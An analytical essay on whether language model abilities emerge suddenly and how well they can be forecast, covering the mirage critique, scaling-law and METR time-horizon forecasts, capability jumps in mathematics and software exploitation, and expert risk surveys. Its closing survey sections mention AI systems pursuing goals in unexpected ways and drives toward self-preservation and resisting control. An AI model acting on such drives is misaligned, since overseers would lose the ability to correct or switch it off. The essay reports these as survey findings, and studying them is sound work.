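To test this idea, the researchers examined how in-context learning works and tested models on a range of tasks, including some that seemed to require complex reasoning. They also compared results across model sizes and training data. The University of Bath (2024) reported that the team ran thousands of experiments. As an example, it cited models' ability to answer questions about social situations. Earlier research had suggested that models can do this because they "know" about social life, but the team attributed it to in-context learning. They concluded that in-context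 learning, together with memory and fluency in language, explains what the models can and can't do.

Lu and colleagues' explanation, that emergent abilities come from in-context learning, is a reasonable account of many benchmark results. It is also a reason not to assume that a model reasons the way a person would. But in-context learning is an emergent ability too, and was the main example of emergence for Bommasani and colleagues in 2021. Lu and colleagues may therefore have reduced many surprising abilities to a single, very general one.

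The finding also doesn't settle the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. A model's ability to learn from examples could improve gradually or suddenly as the model grows. In both cases, someone would still have to work out which tasks the next model will be able to learn.

### "No existential threat"

The University of Bath announced the study in August 2024. The university began its press release by saying that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they can't pick up new skills by themselves. It also called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the team's member at Bath, added that it would be premature to regulate AI on the basis of perceived existential threats.

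His argument, which Tayyar Madabushi, in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, set out for policymakers, runs roughly as follows:

1. The abilities that people call emergent come from in-context learning, memory and fluency.
2. A model therefore needs explicit instructions for all but the simplest tasks.
3. A model that needs explicit instructions can't plan or pursue something dangerous by itself.
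4. Therefore, language models do not pose an existential threat.

If the first two steps are right, they count against one fear, that a chatbot will spontaneously form a plan and carry it out. The third step is the problem, because a person or another program can supply the instructions. By the time of the release, developers had built systems such as Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompt a language model to work toward a goal. A model that needs detailed instructions to help with a weapon is safer than one that doesn't, but it is still dangerous to give to someone who has the instructions.

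The release acknowledged that people could misuse the technology, such as for fake news and fraud, but didn't explain why misuse would be limited to harms like these. Amodei, for example, had warned the Senate about people asking models for help with biological weapons, not about models acting alone.

Lu and colleagues also claimed too much about models they hadn't tested. DailyAI's *Study challenges the narrative of AI posing an ‘existential threat’* (2024) quotes them as saying their findings apply to any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, "regardless of scale". But a model that sometimes invents facts may reason well at other times, as people do. By their standard, almost no improvement in reasoning would count against the theory until models stopped making things up.

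The release's forecast that these models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew did badly. Little more than a year later, the best models were solving Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. New training methods account for part of this progress, so the forecast may still be correct if read narrowly, but that doesn't help a policymaker who took it as reassurance about AI.

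The Technical University of Darmstadt, whose researcher Iryna Gurevych led the team, announced the same study differently. The headline of TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) described independent, complex thinking as "not (yet) possible after all", where "yet" leaves open the possibility that later models could do it. The only part of the announcement that bears on humanity's survival is Gurevych's caveat that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." Bath also printed that sentence, in the last paragraph of its release.

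### How the Bath claim traveled

Most headlines and opening lines repeated the University of Bath's message that large language models pose no existential threat. New Atlas asked whether people would end up plugged into the Matrix and reported that the researchers said no. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* said that the models can't "grow smart enough to kill us all — to put it bluntly". In the Philippines, the Inquirer headlined its story *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans* (2024).

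The Inquirer's headline broadened the claim in two ways. It referred to AI in general, though Lu and colleagues had studied only language models. It also extended the claim from existential threats to catastrophes, but ruling out a threat to humanity as a whole doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

DailyAI was more doubtful. It pointed out that each generation of models brings new abilities and risks, and described a test in which the voice feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o unexpectedly began speaking in a copy of the user's voice. This did not threaten humanity, but it did not fit well with the release's assurance that models are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

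The optimistic stories of 2023 and 2024 presented predictability as already established, but researchers were still working on it in 2026. That May, Stanford HAI reported on a new method, borrowed partly from the statistics of educational testing, that makes it much cheaper to predict how the largest language models will improve with scale. It said the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. The older story also persisted, and Harris was still telling interviewers the Persian version of it that April.

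## Did later abilities arrive with warning?

Some later abilities arrived with warning. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI correctly forecast how well it would do on part of a coding test, and the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has followed a fairly regular curve for years. But most abilities have no such forecast. In 2026, AI's results in mathematics and hacking improved so fast that published descriptions of its limits went out of date within months. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that "we should be able to see it coming", and this has been more accurate for average performance than for particular skills.

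An ability can surprise people in three ways. It may be missing from one model and strong in a slightly larger one trained the same way, as Wei and colleagues claimed in 2022. It may appear suddenly in time, as when a company's next product is a far larger model and the sizes in between are never released. Or it may develop gradually and still surprise people because nobody was tracking it. The mirage critique addresses only the first case. People who have to prepare for a dangerous ability care more about when it arrives and whether anyone warned them.

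### From computing power to a test score

Developers usually take two steps to predict what a planned model will be able to do. First, they train small models with increasing amounts of computing power, fit a scaling law to their losses, and use it to predict the planned model's loss. Then they use the small models' results to estimate what test score goes with that loss.

The first step works well as long as the developer keeps the same training recipe. Better data or a better algorithm shifts the whole curve, and the old fit no longer applies. Loss per token also depends on how the model's software divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, its loss per token is 2.0 when the passage is divided into 50 tokens and 2.5 when it is divided into 40 longer ones, though the model predicts the text equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As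 Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's published figures, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4.

The second step fails more often. One reason is all-or-nothing scoring. Another is that after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability that the original loss doesn't reflect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

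### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI had already come close to the kind of advance prediction that Wei found missing from the critique. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most one thousandth.

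For the coding forecast, OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce a working program. The average of this logarithm over many problems improved along a simple curve as computing power grew. On this scale, a rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent is as large as a rise from 10 percent to 100 percent, so small early gains are easy to see. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, and most of them were accurate.

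This is the best evidence for the reassuring view, since the forecasters chose a smooth metric beforehand and tested it on a much larger model. But they left out the 15 hardest problems. Researchers can estimate a pass rate only if the small models sometimes succeed, so the method works best for abilities that small models already have weakly and helps least with those that would surprise people most.

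The same report describes a task on which a forecast would have failed. In this task, called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it won. Models had been getting worse at this as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contests

Forecasters outside the companies had to predict scores by date, without knowing what anyone planned to train. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, they expected the best AI to score about 13 percent on math by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50 percent. "The A.I. Dilemma" had cited these forecasts.

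That miss doesn't show that math ability jumps at some model size. The forecasters could have misjudged how much companies would spend, how much training methods would improve, or how far either would raise the score. CSET noted that the next year's forecasts were better, which may mean that the forecasters had learned to expect faster progress. That kind of correction helps with a well-known test, where last year's error is on record, but not with a skill that has never been tested.

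### Why a better model can give a worse answer

In their 2025 paper on prediction, Schaeffer and his larger group found one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. The scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08, with the rest going to words that aren't options. A larger model has learned to answer with one of the options, and gives the correct one 0.30 and the wrong one 0.35. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is much better, at 1.20 compared with 2.30, but it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each likely wrong option changes as models grow. Schaeffer's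 group followed the calculation from the raw probabilities to the final score and found that the relationship with computing power weakened at each stage.

The finding qualifies the 2023 critique, which had presented the Brier score as a way to remove the jumps in multiple-choice results. That score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, so it can look smooth in hindsight and still be hard to predict.

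Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the two-step method works. Performance followed a predictable trend on only 39 percent of the tasks they examined. On others it got worse, moved erratically or jumped, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. A forecaster who sees a good fit on one task can't assume the method will work on the next.

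Chance also limits forecasting. Zhao and colleagues found that identical small models could succeed or fail depending on their random starting numbers. They argue that a forecaster has to predict both how likely a training run is to succeed and how well a successful run performs. If 60 percent of runs at some size succeed and score 80, while the rest fail and score 5, the average of 50 is the right forecast for the group but is wrong by at least 30 points for every model in it.

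### Fine-tuning as an early signal

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues looked for early signs of an ability in models that still failed a task completely. They gave small models extra training, called fine-tuning, on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller size than models without this training, and more examples lowered that size further. By measuring how the size changed with the number of examples, the researchers could estimate how large a model would need to be to start succeeding without fine-tuning.

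"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested whether finetuning small models could help predict when larger models would gain an ability. It used four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, on which public models had already shown a sudden jump in performance. In some cases, results from small models alone correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more computing power would have the ability.

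At the growth rate given in the UK government's 2023 paper, about sixfold a year, training compute takes around nine months to increase fourfold. That much warning would be useful to a regulator, but it would not have helped with GPT-3, whose largest version was thirteen times the size of the next largest. The method also needs training examples, which are easy to get for grade-school math. For a biological weapon, a tester would have to collect instructions that work and teach them to a model, which is more or less what the test is supposed to prevent.

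### The steadiest record

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous skills, produces the most regular measure of AI's practical ability. It measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the method. METR paid people extra for speed or success, and counted them as failing if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. It used the geometric mean of the successful times, so that a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counted as a two-hour task. Then it gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours. The horizon doubled about every seven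 months.

Later models beat the forecast, though not by much at first. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their task length one to three months earlier than the curve predicted. With a doubling time of seven months, their task lengths were roughly 10 to 35 percent longer than expected.

A small error like that can come from a change in the trend, and here it did. METR's original report had mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, on the evidence of only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on its later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, the two rates give very different futures:

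| Time after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 hours | 9 hours |
| 2 years | 9 hours | 97 hours |

Both curves are smooth. If progress followed the faster one, a government that had planned for the slower one would find after a year that it had a year less to prepare than it expected, even though no ability had improved suddenly.

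Some of the regularity depends on the unit, which is how long a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The mirage critique also applies here, because a model improving at a constant rate would appear to improve faster below 30 minutes. This probably doesn't explain the faster trend of 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

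The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

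A time horizon measured on software tasks also leaves out many skills. METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster who extended the software trend to every kind of work would have overestimated the models on such tasks, so forecasts don't always err by underestimating AI. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

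### Does a level of loss tell us which abilities to expect?

If each dangerous ability appeared at a known loss, developers could stop before they reached it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something that sounds similar. He calls progress in predicting text "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI" and wants companies to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026) summarizes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

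This ties a level of loss to a safety requirement, not to a particular ability. OpenAI's figures give a loss for each of 13 models, so anyone can look up what a model at that level could do, but only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, complained that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the chart. The complaint is fair about most abilities, though OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 was nearly an exception. Du and colleagues' threshold of about 2.2 can't supply those predictions, because it applies only to models trained on their mixture of text.

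The chart shows that loss and ability are only loosely linked. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems, and nearly all of the gain came from what the company did after the text-prediction stage. Someone who watched only the loss would have concluded that very little was happening.

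Models with the same loss have also become more capable over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall. Ivanov's estimate ranges from 35 to 75 percent of that rate, and he isn't sure it applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a loss limit that kept a harmful ability out of reach this year might not do so next year.

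Kaplan still thinks loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be right after the text-prediction stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well loss matches his impression of how useful models are. Both can be right about general strength, but loss alone is not enough to warn of one skill, such as writing software that breaks into a bank.

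### The bend of 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham looked at the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models had not seen. They found that loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On these fitted lines, loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years before the change and by 0.12 in the nine months after it.

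These small drops add up over a long answer. A drop of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by 2 percent, and a drop of 0.156 raises it by 17 percent. For a passage of 100 tokens, the first drop makes the exact passage about nine times as likely, and the second makes it about six million times as likely. One cannot tell from either figure which programs the model can now write, since most programs can be written correctly in many ways.

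The bend is abrupt when plotted against time. OpenAI didn't publish the computing power used, so outsiders can't tell whether the bend would also be abrupt when plotted against that, and Raschka says he would love to see that graph. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the text-prediction stage, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If the company fixed its problems, applied all the delayed ideas at once and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well before, the loss would fall steeply for a while with no change in how research works. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

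The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The blog disagrees but notes that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small.

Broader measures of ability did not show the same change in trend as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer. A model that predicts text better might gain less from a long chain of reasoning, so its final scores would rise less than its loss suggests. METR presents this as a hypothesis, checked less thoroughly than its usual reports. For a forecaster, the mismatch means that the second step, from loss to performance, failed again in the same year that the first step changed most.

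Other speed-ups have come from changes in method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, around 2024. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, improved at a steady rate throughout. Epoch AI suggests that this was because recent training hadn't focused on that kind of work.

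The timing of speed-ups also differs by company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a METR study which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this to AI's help with AI research, which would be a worrying sign that the acceleration could feed itself. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had sped up by the same factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Each company had one speed-up, and perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from reasoning methods a year later. A one-time gain would leave a faster but steady trend, while a feedback loop should keep making the trend steeper. A year of data from one company is too little to tell which explanation is right.

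Even a perfect measure warns only the people who can see it. OpenAI published its figures nine months after the bend.

### When steady gains feel sudden

Programmers noticed a change before the loss figures came out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved only incrementally, but "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly handle many harder coding problems. Yann Dubois of OpenAI gives a similar account in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He attributes the feeling of sudden progress partly to reliability, which developers raise by reducing the error rate at each step.

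The mirage critique's arithmetic applies here too, because a small improvement at each step of a long task can determine whether the model finishes it. OpenAI could anticipate this change by measuring the error rate, but its customers could see only that a tool that used to fail now worked.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

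That is very abrupt in calendar time, but two scores eight months apart don't show what happened between them. GPT-3's addition scores were hard to interpret for the same reason.

The perfect score also came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, so almost 30 points depended on the software around the model. A safety tester who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what a determined user could get out of the model, as the argument from hidden abilities would lead us to expect.

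### Mathematics

A year earlier, AI's contributions to research mathematics had been small. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) included four new mathematical results that GPT-5 had helped to find, and described the model's contributions as modest.

By May 2026, OpenAI had a result that Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* treated as a major advance. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the system "got lucky" and had found one of the rare problems where experts had missed a fairly simple approach. The magazine wrote that language models still could not produce genuinely new, groundbreaking ideas. But Litt also guessed that such problems would turn out to be "actually not that rare", which was the better forecast. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported a set of results for which the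 company's system had generated the arguments, while people prepared the manuscripts and helped put the proofs into computer-checkable form.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The solution came four months after the magazine described what AI couldn't do. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's claim to the method.

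Mathematics is scored strictly, since a proof with a gap in it doesn't count. A smoother metric that gave partial credit for each step could in principle have given more warning, but nobody could have listed the steps of this proof before somebody found it. Windows on Theory raised this objection in 2023 with its example of parity, and here it applies to a real problem.

The Navier–Stokes result also depended on how much work OpenAI was willing to pay for. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent. A tester who gave the same model an afternoon would probably have reported that it couldn't solve the problem. An ability that depends on the budget can therefore appear when somebody spends more, without a new model. The 2022 graphs and the mirage critique don't cover this case, since both compare models of different sizes.

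### How far did Anthropic foresee Mythos Preview's hacking skills?

Hacking is the best test of Schaeffer's assurance because developers had been watching this dangerous ability closely for years. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public.

Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In one comparison, the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

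Opus 4.6 had been out for about two months, so the change came quickly. This doesn't establish whether the ability appears abruptly as model size increases, because the two models differed in more than size and there was no intermediate model to test.

Whether the skill was unforeseen is harder to answer. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that the gap was unlikely to last very long. The company was right about the direction but gave no date. The test itself also gave a faint signal, because Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A test with only 20 attempts would most likely have missed it. Schaeffer and colleagues had found the same kind of early sign in small GPT-3 models. But a rate that low doesn't show how soon it will rise, and anyone who had relied on Opus 4.6's near-total failure would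 have been badly wrong within weeks.

Testing the finished model before its release did give a clear warning. Anthropic then gave selected companies and organizations access to the model so they could start repairing their software. They had time to prepare because Anthropic decided to wait, and that time would last only until another developer built an equally capable model and released it without waiting.

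## Did experts' estimates of the risk change?

Surveys of AI researchers show little change in how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the summer of 2022, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. In October 2023, six months after the mirage critique, the median was still 5 percent, although researchers expected AI to outperform people at everything 13 years sooner than they had in 2022. No published survey seems to have asked the same experts about sudden jumps before and after the critique, so it's impossible to say how much the dispute affected researchers' estimates of the risk.

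### What would show that the debate changed minds?

A survey could show whether the debate changed experts' estimates only if it questioned the same people before and after the critique came out in April 2023. Otherwise, a change in the average might just mean that different people had answered. The survey would also need a question about sudden jumps in ability, because some researchers never believed in them, and those who did might have feared AI for other reasons.

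The hardest part is separating the critique's effect from that of other events around that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about six weeks before the critique. Suppose GPT-4 raised the average researcher's estimate of the risk by 2.5 percentage points, and the critique then lowered it by 2. A survey would show a rise of only half a point, making it look as if neither had much effect.

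An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of experts to read the critique and the other half to read an unrelated article, and ask everyone for an estimate before and after. If the first group's average fell from 12 to 10 percent while the second group's stayed at 12, the critique would probably have caused the difference. Researchers could still run this experiment, though many experts have already heard of the critique.

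### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts has the most useful data, because it asked nearly the same questions before and after the critique. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded between 12 June and 3 August 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the next survey, from October 2023. For that survey, the group invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

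Each person received a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers varies:

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Chance of the same outcome because people can't control advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
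| Chance that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 answers) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 answers) |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |

The estimates in the first two rows hardly changed. But only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. Allowing for chance, the true average could have changed by anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. The data rule out a large change in the average researcher's estimate, but not a modest one.

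Only the third row suggests that researchers became less worried. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. This probably reflects a general move away from extreme answers rather than the influence of the critique. Researchers also gave less probability to extremely good outcomes, which the critique gave them no reason to do, and their answers to the direct questions about extinction show no similar drop.

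Expectations about the speed of AI progress changed much more. Between 2016 and 2022, the date in the last row moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year. Grace and colleagues note that this last period included the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival chatbots. The critique can't explain the shift, because it gives no reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

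Oddly, researchers came to expect AI much sooner but didn't come to see it as more dangerous. According to the argument from fast, steady progress, having less time to prepare should increase the risk. Perhaps most researchers didn't accept that argument, or perhaps something else reassured them. The critique could have helped reassure them, but neither survey contains evidence that it did.

### Problems with the comparison

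The 2022 survey is also an awkward baseline because it opened in the same month that Wei and colleagues released their paper on emergent abilities, so many respondents would not have read the paper yet. The claim about jumps both spread and drew criticism between the two surveys. If the claim raised researchers' estimates and the criticism then lowered them, the survey results would look much as they do.

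In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related one from 2019, so that it could compare the same researchers' answers over time. But all of those surveys came before the critique. The published comparison between 2022 and 2023 uses separate samples, although Grace and colleagues checked that researchers who had published at the two original conferences answered much like the larger group.

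The median estimate of 5 percent may be a poor measure of whether an argument has persuaded anyone. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that worried researchers hadn't inflated the result by responding more often. But if people who have barely thought about the arguments give the same median as everyone else, an important argument could gain or lose support without changing the median.

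The wording of a question also affects the estimates a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the year by which respondents saw an even chance of it moved from 2047 to 2116. That 69-year gap is more than five times the change between the surveys, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues also see signs that the researchers they surveyed aren't accurate forecasters. In 2023, those researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

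AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its 2025 FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey also appeared in a journal as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), so a citation dated 2025 may refer to opinions from October 2023. Rylan Schaeffer, the critique's lead author, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, both agreed to be acknowledged as participants in the 2023 survey. The answers are anonymous, so there's no way to compare their views of the risk.

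### Do researchers expect sudden change or surprises?

In both surveys, the question closest to the topic of jumps was about an "intelligence explosion". AI Impacts asked how likely it was that once AI did nearly all research, it would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Belief in that kind of sudden change evidently persisted after the critique, which gave little reason to abandon it because the belief doesn't depend on any test score.

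In 2023 the researchers also answered new questions about what the best AI systems would be like in 2043. Of the roughly 650 people who answered each question, 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 percent thought the same about systems frequently behaving in ways that surprise people. In a separate question about 2028, only 20 percent thought users would more likely than not be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

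Six months after the critique, most researchers still expected AI to surprise people. This fits the arguments from unforeseen and hidden abilities better than the argument from sudden jumps. A chess program can surprise its programmer with every move, even if its playing strength has increased steadily for years. But the questions were new, so nobody can tell whether the same researchers would have expected more or fewer surprises before April 2023.

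### What do researchers mean by "emergent"?

Experts disagree about what "emergent abilities" means, so a survey that only asked whether they believed in such abilities would be hard to interpret. *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (Rogers, 2023), a talk at a language technology conference in Copenhagen that November, began with a live poll of the audience on the subject. A poll like this can help start a discussion, but one audience isn't a reliable sample of the field.

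In a talk, the computational linguist Anna Rogers used "emergent property" to mean something a model does without explicit training, by generalizing beyond its training data. Rogers argued that nobody had shown that language models have any emergent properties in this sense, and that researchers didn't yet have the methods to find out. Rogers also noted in the talk's abstract that public discussion sometimes treats emergent properties as a threat to humanity's existence.

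Rogers's objection differs from the mirage critique. Schaeffer and colleagues could test their claim by rescoring answers a model had already given. To test for emergence in Rogers's sense, researchers would have to search the training data for anything similar to the task, and many companies don't release that data. The dispute over PaLM and Bengali shows why access to the data matters, because it was about what text the model had been trained on.

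A poll asking whether language models have emergent abilities would count two researchers who answered "no" as agreeing, even if they meant different things. One might mean that abilities grow smoothly, and may still expect AI to become extremely powerful within a few years. The other might mean that models only recombine what was in their training data, and may doubt that AI will ever become that powerful.

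In May and June 2022, before the critique, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether artificial general intelligence was an important concern and on whether language models understand language.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what their peers would say. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers thought that scaling up could solve real-world problems and how many thought benchmarks were useful. Many researchers were therefore already skeptical of the kind of evidence that Wei and colleagues were about to publish. The critique may have only confirmed their doubts, so a later survey that found widespread doubt about jumps wouldn't prove that the critique had caused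 it.

### Can a short argument change experts' minds?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, another was the technologist Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

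Opinions moved slightly toward greater concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that the experts held stable worldviews that a short reading couldn't shift, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that is true. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Their answers to a typical statement varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With groups that small, two averages could easily differ by 0.7 points by chance. Comparing each person's two answers is a more sensitive test, but it would probably still miss a small effect.

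None of the nine statements is about sudden jumps. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed with one statement that drives toward self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Here "emerge" means that the drives appear without anyone putting them there on purpose, whether suddenly or gradually, so an expert who fully accepted the mirage critique could still agree with the statement.

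Field explained the disagreement differently. The experts' answers fell into two groups of related beliefs. Experts in one group tended to see AI as a tool without goals of its own that people can always switch off, while those in the other expected it to act more like an independent agent that resists control. Less worried experts also tended to know less about AI safety concepts. Of all the experts surveyed, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

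Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, which explains about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Still, if experts disagree mainly about whether AI will have goals, a dispute over how to score arithmetic problems was unlikely to change many of their views.

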